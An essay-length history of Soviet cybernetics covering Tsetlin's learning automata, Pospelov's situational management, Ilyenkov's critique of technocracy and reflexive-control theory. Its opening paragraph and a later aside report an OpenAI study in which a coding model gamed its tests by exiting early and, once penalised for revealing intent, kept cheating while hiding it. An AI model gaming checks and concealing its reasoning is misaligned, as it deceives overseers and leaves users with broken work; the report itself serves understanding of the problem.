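AI developers face a version of the nail problem when they train a model with rewards. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model trained to write programs. The model received a reward when its code passed automatic tests, which strengthened the behaviour that had earned it. The developers wanted working programs, but the model learned to make some programs exit before all the tests had run, which the grading system recorded as a success. When the researchers penalised written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

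This closely resembles what happened in the factories. Tests were a proxy for working software, as tonnage was for useful nails. Pressure to look honest led to better concealment, much as Soviet managers learned to submit plausible reports. Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes applies to both cases.

But a Soviet manager had interests of his own. Whatever the target, he would have wanted his bonus, an easy plan for next year and perhaps a quiet life for his workers. The nail plant's target in tonnes did not specify the mixture, so the manager chose one that saved labour. The model had no bonus or workers to consider. As far as the experiment shows, it learned to end tests early because the reward strengthened a shortcut it had happened to find.

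The remedies differ as a result. Burkov and Lerner hoped to make honesty benefit the manager, which works only if he already wants something other than meeting his target. OpenAI's researchers could fix the tests and retrain the model, which no ministry could do with a manager. But a manager knew what nails were for, and he could decide to make the small ones a builder needed even if his target gave him no credit for them.

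## Control without a centre in learning automata and situational management

The designers of OGAS, the proposed national computer network, wanted to bring better information to one main centre. During the same years, other Soviet researchers came to believe that no centre could run so large a system, however good its computers. They worked in mathematics, engineering, medicine and biology, and developed this view at winter schools in Komarovo, a resort near Leningrad, held for ten to fifteen days a year from 1961 to 1970. According to Kirtchik, they agreed that large systems are too complex and uncertain to describe in full, or that the calculations would take too many resources. They looked instead for simple rules by which the parts of a system could coordinate themselves.

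### Systems that nobody designed

Viktor Varshavsky and Dmitry Pospelov, who both belonged to this movement, later explained its ideas in a popular book whose Russian title means "The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor". The English edition, *Puppets Without Strings* (Varshavsky and Pospelov, 1988), begins with the telephone. Someone designed the first exchange, which opened in the United States in 1878, but the world network grew without a designer as separate networks joined up. Each company in it has its own interests, and negotiating over every call would take too long, so they coordinate through payments that depend on how much traffic each one carries and how well.

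The book gives several other reasons for doing without a centre. Information may arrive faster than anyone can process it, as with a weather expert who could forecast tomorrow perfectly but would need a month to do it. A network with ten billion connections always has some broken ones, and it keeps working only because local equipment can switch to other lines. Hardly anyone could state a city's purpose precisely enough for a centre to pursue it. And rival states will not accept a common controller.

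Varshavsky and Pospelov left standards and long-term strategy to central agreement, so their argument is mainly about daily operation. They were less careful when they wrote that centralised control of such systems inevitably fails. Their example came from Aleksei Lyapunov, who had imagined an official gathering all the country's goods wagons in the Urals and sending them out empty to wherever someone needed one. That would be absurd, but a central office could also direct wagons from wherever they stood. Varshavsky and Pospelov also argued that passengers wait less when a taxi dispatcher announces each request and lets the drivers decide who takes it. This was probably true of a dispatcher with a radio, who could not know where every car was. A computer that tracks every car might do better, so the limits of central control depend partly on the technology.

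### Tsetlin's automaton

Parts of a system that receive no instructions need some other way to choose well. The mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin asked how simple a device could be and still do this. He drew on an experiment by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who put rats in a T-shaped maze. Both arms gave electric shocks, but one gave them less often, and the rats gradually came to prefer it. In the 1960s Tsetlin designed a learning automaton, a device that changes its action in response to rewards and penalties. It learned the same kind of preference with a handful of internal states.

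The automaton has a row of *n* states for each action, running from shallow to deep. With two actions, it works like this:

1. The automaton performs the action that its current state belongs to.
2. The environment answers with a penalty, with a fixed probability *p* for that action, or otherwise with a reward.
3. After a reward, the automaton moves one state deeper, or stays where it is if it has reached the deepest state.
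4. After a penalty, it moves one state back. If it is already in the shallowest state, it switches to the shallowest state of the other action.

The automaton keeps no record of past results and never estimates *p*. Its only memory is its position in the row. Once it switches to an action, it stays there for an average of

(1/*p*) × [1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*<sup>*n*−1</sup>] turns, where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

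Suppose one action brings a penalty 20 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The last column of the table shows what happens if these probabilities suddenly swap while the automaton is in the deepest state of the action that used to be better.

| States per action | Turns per visit to the better action | Turns per visit to the worse action | Share of time on the better action | Turns before it switches after the change |
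|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 67% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 105 | 12 | 90% | 21 |
| 10 | 1,747,625 | 283 | 99.98% | 800 |

Tsetlin called behaviour expedient if it brought fewer penalties on average than choosing at random. In this example, random choice brings a penalty 30 per cent of the time. The automaton reduces this to about 27 per cent with one state per action and 22 per cent with three, while the best possible figure is 20 per cent. Expedience is therefore a modest standard, which an automaton can meet while still making many bad choices.

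Extra states help much less if even the better action usually brings a penalty, because the automaton then keeps drifting back towards the states where it switches actions. With penalties of 60 and 80 per cent, no number of states lets it spend more than 75 per cent of its time on the better action. V. Krylov, one of several researchers who proposed variants, had his automaton toss a coin to decide whether to act on a penalty. Varshavsky and Pospelov report that, given enough states, this version can get arbitrarily close to the best result in any unchanging environment.

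Most environments change, and the automaton with ten states per action would need hundreds of turns to react to a change. The best number of states depends on how often conditions change, which the designer may not know. One of the two authors had proposed an automaton that altered its own rules for moving between states. In computer experiments, it gradually came to perform about as well as an ordinary automaton with the best number of states.

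Soviet researchers also tried the problem on people. Each person had two buttons, one of which produced a rewarding click 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The subjects mostly pressed the better button but kept going back to the worse one, and they got a click only 62 per cent of the time. When the researchers secretly swapped the buttons after every 75 to 100 presses, the figure rose to 72 per cent, almost as good as an automaton with the best memory for those conditions. Varshavsky and Pospelov had no explanation. People may expect conditions to change, which would make it sensible to check the worse button now and then, even though this lowers their score when the odds are fixed.

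### Games among automata

Tsetlin and his colleagues then studied many automata in one environment, where the reward for an automaton's action depended on what the others did. No automaton received any information about the others, including whether they existed.

Varshavsky and Pospelov explained such games with a comic novel by Ilya Ilf and Evgeni Petrov, in which swindlers who all claim to be the son of the same revolutionary hero divide the country into districts. Suppose there are ten swindlers, and those in the same district split the money. One district yields 100 rubles a month and every other district yields 40. If two swindlers work in the rich district, they get 50 each, and the other eight get 40 each in districts of their own. Nobody can gain by moving alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Together they make 420 rubles. They would make 460 if only one worked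 in the rich district, but any of the others could then gain 10 rubles by joining him.

Automata with enough memory reach the equilibrium without any agreement. They spread out over the districts and avoid most of the crowding. This is a kind of coordination, but it does not produce the best total. In another of the book's examples, longer memories make the result worse. A hundred workers choose between two logging sites, and pay at each site falls as more people come. With *X* workers at the first site, each earns 400 − 0.02*X*² rubles a month, and with *Y* workers at the second, each earns 280 − 0.4*Y*.

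| | Workers at each site | Pay at the first site | Pay at the second site | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simplest automata, which move after every loss | 63 and 37 | 321 | 265 | 300 |
| Automata with very long memories | 80 and 20 | 272 | 272 | 272 |
| The best total | 51 and 49 | 348 | 260 | 305 |

The simplest automata come close to the best total reward because they are bad at maximizing their own. Automata with longer memories maximize their own reward more accurately, so they crowd into the first site until it yields no more than the second. They all end up with less, even though each one is working correctly.

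One remedy is to put all the wages into a common fund and pay everyone the average. The best split then becomes stable, because nobody can gain by leaving it. But a common fund makes it harder for each worker to see the effect of his own actions. The book describes a young woman at a chemical plant who reads a novel instead of her instruments for two months and receives her bonus both times. When she starts to read the instruments, something goes wrong elsewhere and nobody gets a bonus. Automata with short memories do worse with a common fund than without one, which Tsetlin called "the negative effect of levelling and inadequate consciousness".

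Automata with long memories get better results, but slowly. A student project at Carleton University describes a game of this kind as a vote. A referee rewards or penalises each voter at random, with odds that depend on how everyone has voted. If the voters are Tsetlin automata with long memories, the group eventually does what the referee rewards most. Varshavsky and Pospelov warn that this can take so long that conditions change first, and that the gain shrinks as the number of players grows. They doubt that a common fund could guide people in a group as large as a factory workshop.

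Another remedy is a tax. If the first logging site pays 2,250 rubles a month to the second, the simplest automata settle close to the best split. A third is to have workers swap sites whenever two of them happen to meet, which evens out their incomes without anyone managing a fund. But someone has to calculate the tax for both sites together, and the swaps give the best total only if someone has first put the right number of workers at each site. Although no commander directed the games, a designer decided the group's purpose and what counted as a reward.

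### Situational management

A Tsetlin automaton needs a clear reward or penalty after each action, but the manager of a seaport seldom gets one. Dmitry Pospelov developed situational management for such cases, where a system is too complex or too dependent on people to be fully formalised. He drew on the ideas of Tsetlin's circle and on the seminar about human thinking that he and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin helped to run at the Moscow Energy Institute from 1964 to 1970.

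Kirtchik lists ports, cities, ecosystems and multinational companies among the objects that Pospelov had in mind. These objects are often unique, so a method that works for one may not work for another. Nobody can express their purpose as a formula, so a computer has nothing to maximise. Some of their parts also have free will. A crane operator in a port, for example, may disagree with the plan, go home early or know something that the planner doesn't.

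Pospelov wanted to describe such objects with what he called semiotic models, which include the meanings of things and the roles people play as well as quantities. An ordinary mathematical model of a port might give a ship's distance from its berth in metres, while a semiotic model could use a dispatcher's words, such as "very far", "quite far" or "very close". Pospelov worked out rules for using such words to reason about space, time and causes, in dialogue with Lotfi Zadeh, an American known for his work on fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. He drew on literary scholarship, including Vladimir Propp's analysis of fairy tales, for typical characters and situations.

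He mainly criticised the General Problem Solver, a program by the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Thinking and Automata* (1972), Pushkin and Pospelov objected that it treated thinking as a walk through a maze, with a choice between given options at every step. They argued that people facing real problems seldom know their options in advance. A railway dispatcher with a late goods train has no complete list of possible timetables to compare. He first has to work out what the problem is and what he could do about it. Pospelov knew about this kind of work from Pushkin's research on the psychology of railway dispatching, and he used that research extensively in his own theory.

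Pushkin and Pospelov proposed a different machine, the giromat, whose name came from a novel by Stanisław Lem. It would store a model of its surroundings and use the model to build the maze for itself, including the path to its goal. Pospelov had written in 1969 that a machine could adapt to unexplored surroundings only if its makers created "within it a semiotic system of its external world".

The criticism was fair, because people had to supply the General Problem Solver with the possible states of a problem and the permitted moves. But Pospelov's models also required engineers, mathematicians, psychologists and experienced dispatchers to describe a port or a railway in words that a machine could use. Kirtchik finds some trials in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but judges that the programme remained much more speculative than its American counterpart.

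The semiotic models make it easier for people to stay in command than the giromat would. A dispatcher can read a rule about ships that are "very close" and say that it is wrong, which he could hardly do with a coefficient in a large system of equations. The giromat would generate its own options, so nobody could review them beforehand and remove the dangerous ones.

### What counted as artificial intelligence

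Situational management became central to the official Soviet AI programme. The Academy of Sciences set up its first council on AI in 1973 under Germogen Pospelov, who, as far as the sources show, was not related to the method's inventor. He estimated in 1986 that about 250 people in the country worked on AI, compared with probably several thousand in the United States.

The council's members used "AI" for control systems that dealt with poorly formalised problems and imitated human thinking. This left out some of the best Soviet work on machine learning. At the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis were developing a statistical theory of learning, which deals with how many examples a program needs before a rule that fits them can be trusted on new cases. Mark Aizerman led a competing group at the same institute. Kirtchik reports that none of them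 belonged to the Academy's AI bodies or took part in the international AI congresses held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Officially, research like theirs came under "adaptive systems" and "bionics".

A statistical program can learn to tell letters apart without any description of what letters are for or how a person reads them. Researchers who thought that intelligence meant understanding a situation considered this useful mathematics but not AI. They also had a practical reason to make the distinction, because they wanted a separate council and money for their new field, which therefore had to differ from its neighbours.

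This division was not inevitable. The Komarovo winter school had covered both automata and pattern recognition, and its organiser, Mikhail Bongard, worked at the Institute of Biophysics. Tsetlin's automata would hardly have counted as AI under the later definition, since they learned from rewards and had no model of anything. Yet in a 1998 history of Russian computer science, Dmitry Pospelov still listed artificial intelligence, statistical pattern recognition and neural networks as separate fields.

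Chess gives some idea of the definition's drawbacks. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, spent decades on Pioneer, a program meant to choose moves as a master does. The AI researchers approved of this approach, but Pioneer never became a competitive player, whereas Kaissa, which they did not count as AI, was a champion program. In 1979 Botvinnik proposed using Pioneer's method to plan repairs at power stations, and he later proposed using it to plan the national economy up to 25 years ahead.

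Most of what people now call AI descends from the statistical side of this line. The Soviet definition therefore looks wrong about which methods would succeed, but it was a better guess about which ones people could understand, because Pospelov's models consisted of descriptions that a person could read and correct.

### An orchestra with a score

On 13 February 1922 the Moscow orchestra Persimfans played Beethoven's Third Symphony without a conductor. The strings sat in a circle, some with their backs to the audience, so all the players could see one another. The orchestra remained popular for a decade. Varshavsky and Pospelov took their Russian title from it.

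This image was suggestive in a country with a central plan. Kirtchik calls the underlying picture of society as a system that organises itself through local interactions "potentially subversive". The authors argued in the book that centralised control must fail in systems nobody designed, and a reader could easily have thought of Gosplan. They came close to the subject themselves when they recalled being asked at an international conference whether their results meant that capitalism was more profitable with a simple management system and socialism with an elaborate one. They replied in the book that the question was "not utterly senseless", then cited Lenin on the importance of accounting and praised the Party's attention to management.

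That praise may have been a precaution, but the rest of the book is not very rebellious either. One state publisher issued it in 1984, and another had it translated for foreigners. In the book's example of decentralised control by taxi drivers, senior managers still set the fleet's annual plan, and the dispatcher can overrule a driver in an emergency. The logging tax also comes from above. Like some of the mathematical economists, the authors wanted the state to set rewards and fines instead of giving detailed orders. Germogen Pospelov's "Granite" project of the 1980s was even closer to the existing order, since it was meant to connect the computer systems of factories and planning bodies and coordinate their decisions.

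In a later conference abstract, *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, Kirtchik again calls the vision potentially subversive, but adds that Soviet AI researchers saw modelling and controlling behaviour as their main purpose. Both descriptions seem right. A manager who stops giving orders can still have a great deal of power over people if he decides what they are paid for, and they may find that power harder to notice.

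The orchestra is also a less radical example than it looks. It had no conductor, but Beethoven's score specified what each musician should play and in what order, and the musicians had agreed on what they were trying to do. A society has no such score, and the economists' long argument about what a plan should maximise suggests that one would be hard to write. By the late 1980s, when AI finally had a council independent of cybernetics, Soviet reformers who wanted coordination without orders were talking about markets.

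### When every part behaves sensibly

Varshavsky and Pospelov also described a failure their own methods could produce. Villagers water a ring of gardens from a shared channel, and each garden has a pump. Running every second pump would provide enough water for everyone, so the village association fines villagers for wasting power. Each pump is controlled by an automaton that receives information only about the two neighbouring pumps. If its own pump and both neighbouring pumps are running, the automaton always receives a fine and switches its pump off. If all three are off, it also receives a fine and switches its pump on.

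If every pump starts out running, every automaton receives a fine and switches its pump off. The gardens then get no water, so every automaton receives another fine and switches its pump on again. Each automaton reacts correctly to the information it has, but the village alternates forever between wasting power and having no water.

Greater foresight does not necessarily help. Suppose each automaton predicts what its neighbours will do next. With all the pumps running, it predicts that both neighbours will switch off, so it leaves its own pump on. If every automaton does this, all the pumps keep running. In the simulations, the automata reached the best arrangement only in certain mixtures, for instance when automata that predict their neighbours alternated with automata that don't. The problem arises because the automata are alike, and it could affect any large group of identical machines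 that respond to one another.

In both the logging game and the pump game, only an outside observer can see that the result is bad. The loggers have no reason to move, and no automaton knows how much power the village uses. A decentralised system therefore still needs someone who watches the whole system and can step in.

Varshavsky and Pospelov recognised this need. They compared control systems to the body, where most processes regulate themselves and a central controller takes over in danger. For robots, they thought a centre should give general commands and leave the details to the parts. Their example of such a command was the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. They admitted that they knew little about how to build such a procedure. They also described a group of computers with no central machine, in which a separate unit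 could signal all of them at once, for example to interrupt their calculations. This is close to an off switch, but they presented it as optional and did not say who would decide to use it.

Their last chapter discusses *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian novel about a people who destroy their machines for fear of becoming their slaves. Varshavsky and Pospelov thought that Butler was partly right, but that nobody would give up the benefits of technology, and they recommended decentralised control instead. They wrote that the future of the technical world depends "on man alone". This is hard to reconcile with their opening chapter, where they observed that usually no person or group has set the goals of the large technical systems people live among.

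## Ilyenkov's argument that the machine problem is a problem between people

The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) argued in the 1960s that when a machine seems to rule people, the cause is how people have arranged work and government among themselves. His argument offered an explanation, which Varshavsky and Pospelov did not, of how technical systems could come to direct the lives of the people who had built them.

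Ilyenkov belonged to the Academy's Council for Cybernetics, so he knew the field he was criticising. Timashov (2023), in *Gilbert Simondon and Evald Ilyenkov on Humanism and Technocracy*, dates Ilyenkov's first contribution to 1962, when he wrote the science-fiction satire "The Mystery of the Black Box". The magazine *Novy mir* rejected it, but he published it elsewhere and included it in his 1968 book *On Idols and Ideals*. He also wrote the 1966 essay "Machine and Man: Cybernetics and Philosophy" with two other council members, A. S. Arsen'ev and V. V. Davydov.

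### Thinking as a shared activity

Ilyenkov held that the brain is only the organ people think with. He argued that thought originates outside any single brain, because children learn language and ways of reasoning from other people, who learned them from earlier generations. People who compared the brain with a computer usually assumed instead that thinking takes place inside one head. Ilyenkov's view was close to the theory of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who had described a child's development as essentially social.

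Chukhrov (2020), in *The philosophical disability of reason*, retells one of Ilyenkov's illustrations. In 1963 two psychologists founded a boarding school for deaf-blind children at Zagorsk, with Ilyenkov's theoretical support. One pupil, Alexander Suvorov, later graduated from Moscow University and defended a dissertation in psychology. A student once asked him how his mind could have developed if everything in the mind comes through the senses. Suvorov answered that he and his fellow pupils saw and heard "by the eyes of all our friends, all people, all humankind".

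The case is good evidence of how much other people contribute to a mind, but weaker evidence that the brain is secondary, because every pupil at Zagorsk had a human brain. Dubrovsky (2023), in *К 50-летию дискуссии с Э.В. Ильенковым по проблеме идеального*, was still arguing about how to interpret the Zagorsk results half a century after he began debating with Ilyenkov.

If thought depends on a whole society, a perfect copy of one brain would not be enough to reproduce it. According to Chukhrov, the 1966 essay concludes that creating artificial thought would require creating an entire civilisation of machines, independent of the human one. This condition is very demanding, but it does not make a thinking machine impossible in principle.

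### What people fear when they fear machines

The three philosophers then turned to existing machines. In the passage Kirtchik translates, they wrote that Western experts were entangled in the problem of man and machine because they did not know how to pose it as a social problem. For the philosophers, the real subject was "the relationship between man and man, mediated by the material body of civilization". This body consists of the things people have made, including modern machinery, and through which they deal with one another.

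For example, a worker on an assembly line may feel that the conveyor drives him, but a manager chose its speed, and competitors may have left the manager little choice. A different conveyor would not change the worker's position. On this view, fear of the machine is a displaced fear of how people use one another. That fear is of something real, so reassurances about what computers cannot do won't remove it.

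Ilyenkov thought the mistake arose as every myth does, when people take something partly true and apply it far outside its proper limits. A person resembles a machine in some ways, but enthusiasts for cybernetics concluded that a person is only a machine. He called the resulting outlook technocratic because it treats the growth of one all-embracing Machine as the goal of history and living people as its talking tools. Timashov quotes his complaint that this myth gave a scientific blessing to the fact that most people still had to do a machine's work.

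In *Humanism and Science*, Ilyenkov described where this worship of science could end. The priests of a deified science might announce that humanity had completed its service and that a thinking machine with greater abilities would replace it. People would have to accept their own sacrifice because of their biological limits. Korsakov (2025), in *Марксизм и предметность человека*, links the technocratic outlook that Ilyenkov attacked to present-day transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

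### The state as a machine

The Soviet critics of 1950 had also said that the danger lay with the people who owned the machines, but they meant capitalists. Ilyenkov went much further by counting the market, the state bureaucracy and other hierarchical systems of *upravlenie* as machines, since people serve as parts in them too. In print he mainly criticised the capitalist world, although Timashov also finds barely concealed criticism of the socialist countries. He was blunter in his private papers. Drawing on archival texts from the 1960s, Maidansky (2024) reports that Ilyenkov considered the state "the most malignant and inhuman" of all the machines people have made. He saw the Soviet form of socialism as an ugly realisation of the dream of a machine smarter than man.

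Ilyenkov did not think that changing the owner would be enough. In a 1966 paper on Hegel, he called state ownership only a necessary first step. The second was to give every individual, "and not only some", the work and education needed to reach the heights of modern culture. Both "Materialist" and the 1955 defenders of cybernetics had assumed that a computer in Soviet hands would serve the people. Ilyenkov's second step offers a test of that assumption, which is whether a new machine leaves the people who work with it more able to direct their own lives.

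### "The Mystery of the Black Box"

The story's hero, a cyberneticist called Adam Adamich, believes that the brain is not essentially different from a computer. Evolution improves the brain very slowly, so he builds an artificial intelligence to speed thinking up. It grows into a network of machines that learn and improve themselves without his help.

One of the most advanced machines, a "thinking ear", learns to hear every sound on the planet. There is no sound in space, so it has nothing left to learn, but its program still orders it to improve. This contradiction makes it malfunction. The network then puts a higher machine, the Black Box, in charge. The Black Box makes surplus data disappear and neutralises any contradiction that troubles the other machines. In the end, the machines convict Adam Adamich of excessive thinking, cut off his head and replace it with a memory device.

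In cybernetics, a black box is a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Ilyenkov's Black Box has no plan for the world, but it becomes the ruler by removing whatever stops the other machines from carrying out their instructions. The machine ear has a quantity to increase but no reason to increase it, whereas people want to hear for reasons such as conversation or music and can tell when they have heard enough. Optimisation becomes a form of power when the people or machines in charge can treat every objection to a goal as an obstacle to reaching it. The economists at TsEMI spent years arguing about what a plan should maximise, but nobody could have that argument under the Black Box, because it would treat doubt about the goal as a fault to remove.

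Ilyenkov also had real officials in mind. In a second satire, written in 1978, a bored scholar founds a new science combining the study of dogs and cinema. He plans to recruit academicians with garbled names, including a version of Viktor Glushkov's. The scholar's name alludes to Boris Ukraintsev, an engineer and former Party functionary who became director of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy in 1974. By then, physicists and engineers were taking many of the leading posts in Soviet philosophy, so Ilyenkov had a professional grievance as well as a philosophical objection. This may be why he treated cybernetics as a rival worldview when most Soviet AI researchers already described computers as tools.

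### Contradiction

Ilyenkov thought that no formal machine could fully reproduce human thought. Like other dialectical philosophers, he held that thinking advances through contradictions. In *Humanism and Science* he wrote that every real problem must first appear as an unresolved contradiction.

People often find that their reason and conscience conflict. Ilyenkov argued that this happens because society puts people in situations where they can help one person only by harming another. The solution was to change those situations, which he believed only communism could do. He rejected Kant's view that conscience should decide, the opposing view that science should, and the compromise of teaching some ethics to scientists and some science to everyone else. A reader who disagrees about communism can still recognise his method of questioning what makes two answers seem necessary instead of choosing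 between them.

He thought a computer could not do this because its logic does not allow contradictions. As Chukhrov puts it, an algorithm has to solve a paradox or neutralise it, which is what the Black Box does. But this argument confuses the workings of a computer with the information it handles. A switch can't be on and off at once, yet a computer made of reliable switches can store two theories that contradict each other, compare them and look for a shared assumption.

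Another passage in the essay suggests a better argument. Ilyenkov quotes Friedrich Engels, who wrote that when most people come to feel that slavery or serfdom is unjust, the feeling shows that the economy has outgrown the practice, even if economists cannot yet explain why. Ilyenkov thought that ordinary people notice such problems early because they are affected by them. The argument would be that a computer lacks this reason to notice them, since they do not affect it. This resembles Andryushchenko's argument that machines have no needs and has a similar limit, because it explains why a machine would not mind a contradiction but not why it could not resolve one.

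In a book that Chukhrov discusses, Arkady Ursul and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, who had worked with Dmitry Pospelov, defended the machines on dialectical grounds. They argued that reasoning gradually turns into fixed procedure, so anyone who refuses to count procedure as thought narrows the concept of thought. Long division, for example, must once have taken ingenuity, and now children do it by rote. As Chukhrov reconstructs his position, Ilyenkov held that reasoning changes in quality when it becomes a procedure and is then no longer thought. He could defend this consistently, but it means that anything a machine learns to do will stop counting as thought because a machine can do it.

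### Kolmogorov's objection and Lotman's proposal

Kolmogorov, whose lecture on automata Ilyenkov opposed, shared the doubts about existing machines but objected to people who "hide behind the fact that there is no dialectic in the machine". He also pointed out that a very large number of elements, each doing simple arithmetic, can acquire qualitatively new properties. Ilyenkov could hardly reject this, because it was a standard principle of dialectics.

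Kolmogorov's objection does not apply to everything Ilyenkov wrote. The 1966 essay disclaimed any wish to limit cybernetics or computing, and asked that cybernetics develop in alliance with sober scientific ideas, above all those of philosophy. But it described these ideas as already worked out, which leaves little room for an experiment to prove the philosophers wrong, and on that point the objection is fair.

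Yuri Lotman, the leading figure of the Tartu–Moscow school of semiotics, which studied culture as a system of signs, also believed that thought has a social origin. Ilyenkov took this mainly as a reason to doubt the cyberneticists, but Lotman used it more productively, as a starting point for research. In his 1977 article "Brain – Text – Culture – Artificial Intelligence", he proposed that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, a collective consciousness, rather than from the individual mind. Kirtchik notes that both men thought of intelligence as a dialogue driven by contradiction.

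Language models make this difference important. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with part of the inheritance that Soviet sceptics thought no machine could have. Someone who believes that thought belongs to the brain can dismiss a language model because it is not a brain, but Ilyenkov's premise makes that harder for him. Pushkin and Ursul had already argued that if society produces consciousness, cybernetics might be able to model it as a social product.

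Chukhrov, writing about algorithms in general, makes the argument Ilyenkov would probably have made in reply. Thinking develops through the body, practical activity and life among other people, and a text is only what that activity leaves behind. Suvorov's case supports both sides. He learned a great deal about the world from signs that other people passed to him, but he also had hands and needs, and lived with the people who taught him. So the argument now depends on how much of a culture its texts record. They leave out much practical skill and the views of people who never had the chance to write.

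Ivashchuk (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a perennial issue in philosophy*, observes that what it means to be a thinking being is no longer an abstract question once AI threatens the jobs of programmers as well as call-centre workers. Ilyenkov would have expected work to make the question urgent. A language model also fits his description of a machine better than any machine he knew, because its answers depend on what millions of people wrote and its owners decide who may use it and for what. The International Friends of Ilyenkov, in *Ilyenkov Texts*, have published a six-page AI summary of 44 pages of *On Idols and Ideals*, out of curiosity about what AI "thinks" of itself.

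### Power and accident

Ilyenkov's argument is most useful against people who hide their decisions behind a machine. He pointed out that science has no consciousness or will, so the commands of a deified science always come from particular people who claim to represent it. Likewise, when an official says that the computer has decided, somebody chose the program and its goal, and somebody benefits from obedience. Today's worries about AI concentrating power also call for finding out who those people are, whether or not the machine can think.

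Ilyenkov paid much less attention to harm that nobody intends. He did write in *Humanism and Science* that circumstances are endless, so a person who trusts only calculation will sooner or later miscalculate and do wrong without noticing. He proposed that when a theory recommends something inhumane, people should presume the theory is mistaken and look for the error. This rule is sensible for an order to build gas chambers, one of his examples. It helps less when the harm looks like success, as it did with the OpenAI model that learned to end its tests early.

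Ilyenkov's story goes further than his theory. Adam Adamich does not want to oppress anyone or lose his head. The disaster happens because he instructs his machines to improve without giving them a condition for stopping. A society without exploitation could make the same mistake, even if all its members agreed on what they wanted.

Timashov compares Ilyenkov with the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), who also condemned the worship of machines but refused to regard them only as means to human ends. Simondon thought that machines had their own ways of working, which people had to study, and that becoming the owners of a machine would not help workers understand it. Ilyenkov wanted to educate everyone to master the whole of human culture, which would presumably include its machines. But he wrote far more about what people do to one another with machines than about how a machine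 might behave in ways nobody expected.

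## Reflexive control and cybernetics after 1991

Ilyenkov believed that people who seemed to obey a machine were really obeying other people. The psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre studied how one person can direct another without a machine or even an order. He worked at TsEMI, the economists' institute in Moscow, before he emigrated to the United States in 1974. His theory of reflexive control describes how to influence people by giving them grounds that lead them to make the desired decision themselves. Soviet officers became interested in it, and it found a wider audience in Russia after 1991.

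### The leaked plan

Suppose commander A wants to cross a river by its north bridge. Commander B has one reserve brigade, which can hold either the north bridge or the south bridge. A cannot order B to leave the north bridge open, but he can do this:

1. A lets B's listening posts pick up radio orders for a crossing in the south.
2. B concludes that A plans to cross in the south.
3. B sends his brigade to the south bridge.
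4. A crosses in the north.

S. P. Rastorguev, a Russian writer on information warfare, restates Lefebvre's idea in *Алгебра информационного противоборства*. One party, A, passes another, B, "grounds" from which B deduces the decision A has already chosen for him. A does not impose his will on B, who draws every conclusion himself and reasons correctly from what he knows.

This is a different control problem from the ones Wiener and Glushkov worked on. A room has no opinion of its thermostat, and steel does not wonder why the operator is blowing air through it. B knows that A exists and wants something, so his response to the radio orders depends on what he thinks of A's motives:

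| What B thinks | Where B sends his brigade | Where A should cross |
|---|---|---|
| The orders are real | South | North |
| A faked the orders to mislead him | North | South |
| A expects him to see through the fake | South | North |

So A cannot learn how B responds to a signal just by watching him, as an engineer could with a furnace. Once B realises that A has steered him, he may respond to the same signal in the opposite way. The method works only while A hides it. B also stays in full formal command, since he still makes every decision himself.

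In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, Thomas (2004) explains how the Russian colonel S. Leonenko measured this kind of reasoning. A's degree of reflex is zero if he ignores B's behaviour, one if he models B as someone who ignores A, and two if he allows for B modelling him in the same way. Thomas adds that the side with the highest degree has the best chance of winning, but the table suggests that A needs to be exactly one step ahead. If A prepares for a suspicious B and crosses in the south, but B has believed the radio, A runs into the brigade.

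B can also defend himself without any insight into A by tossing a coin to decide which bridge to hold. He will then hold the right bridge half the time, whatever A puts on the radio, because A's signals no longer affect his choice. But he also gives up the use of true information about A's plans, which few commanders would like.

### From theory to military doctrine

Russian military deception is much older than the theory of reflexive control. The army had a school of *maskirovka*, or camouflage and deception, as early as 1904. Major General M. D. Ionov began writing about reflexive control in the 1970s. According to Thomas, no Soviet military encyclopaedia listed the term "reflexive control", so Ionov wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. Thomas also counts Dmitry Pospelov and Vladimir Burkov, researchers from other branches of Soviet cybernetics, among the theory's leading civilian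 figures.

American analysts noticed reflexive control in the 1980s. Chotikul (1986) wrote *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* at the US Naval Postgraduate School for a military test force at Kirtland Air Force Base. She argued that the theory was more advanced than Americans realised, and pointed to the interest of Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the General Staff and to a top-secret classification it had received "within the past few years". Her source for the classification was Lefebvre, who had left the Soviet Union twelve years earlier and could hardly have known about it first-hand.

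Russian officers published openly on reflexive control in the 1990s. In 1995 Ionov sorted its methods into four groups: pressuring the enemy, giving him false information, interfering with how he makes decisions, and changing how much time he has to make them. He counted deliberate cruelty to civilians and prisoners as a form of pressure. That stretches the idea a long way, because although a threat does give the victim a ground for a decision, the person threatening him needs to know little about his reasoning except that he is afraid. A theory that includes terror, decoys, ultimatums and lost documents covers most of warfare, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

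Leonenko thought that a computer, because it can check data and calculate options quickly, might expose a deception that would have fooled a tired officer. But its lack of human intuition might also make it easier to fool. He also worried that decisions were passing to machines "incapable of assessing what is occurring". This fear is unusual in Soviet and Russian cybernetics because it concerns a machine that can do harm without a bad goal or a mistake in its program, once an enemy learns the assumptions built into it.

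In 2020 M. A. Amurov of the Federation Council, the upper house of the Russian parliament, argued in *Рефлексивное управление как основа обеспечения военной безопасности современного государства* that reflexive control was driving the changes in military security policy.

### Does it work?

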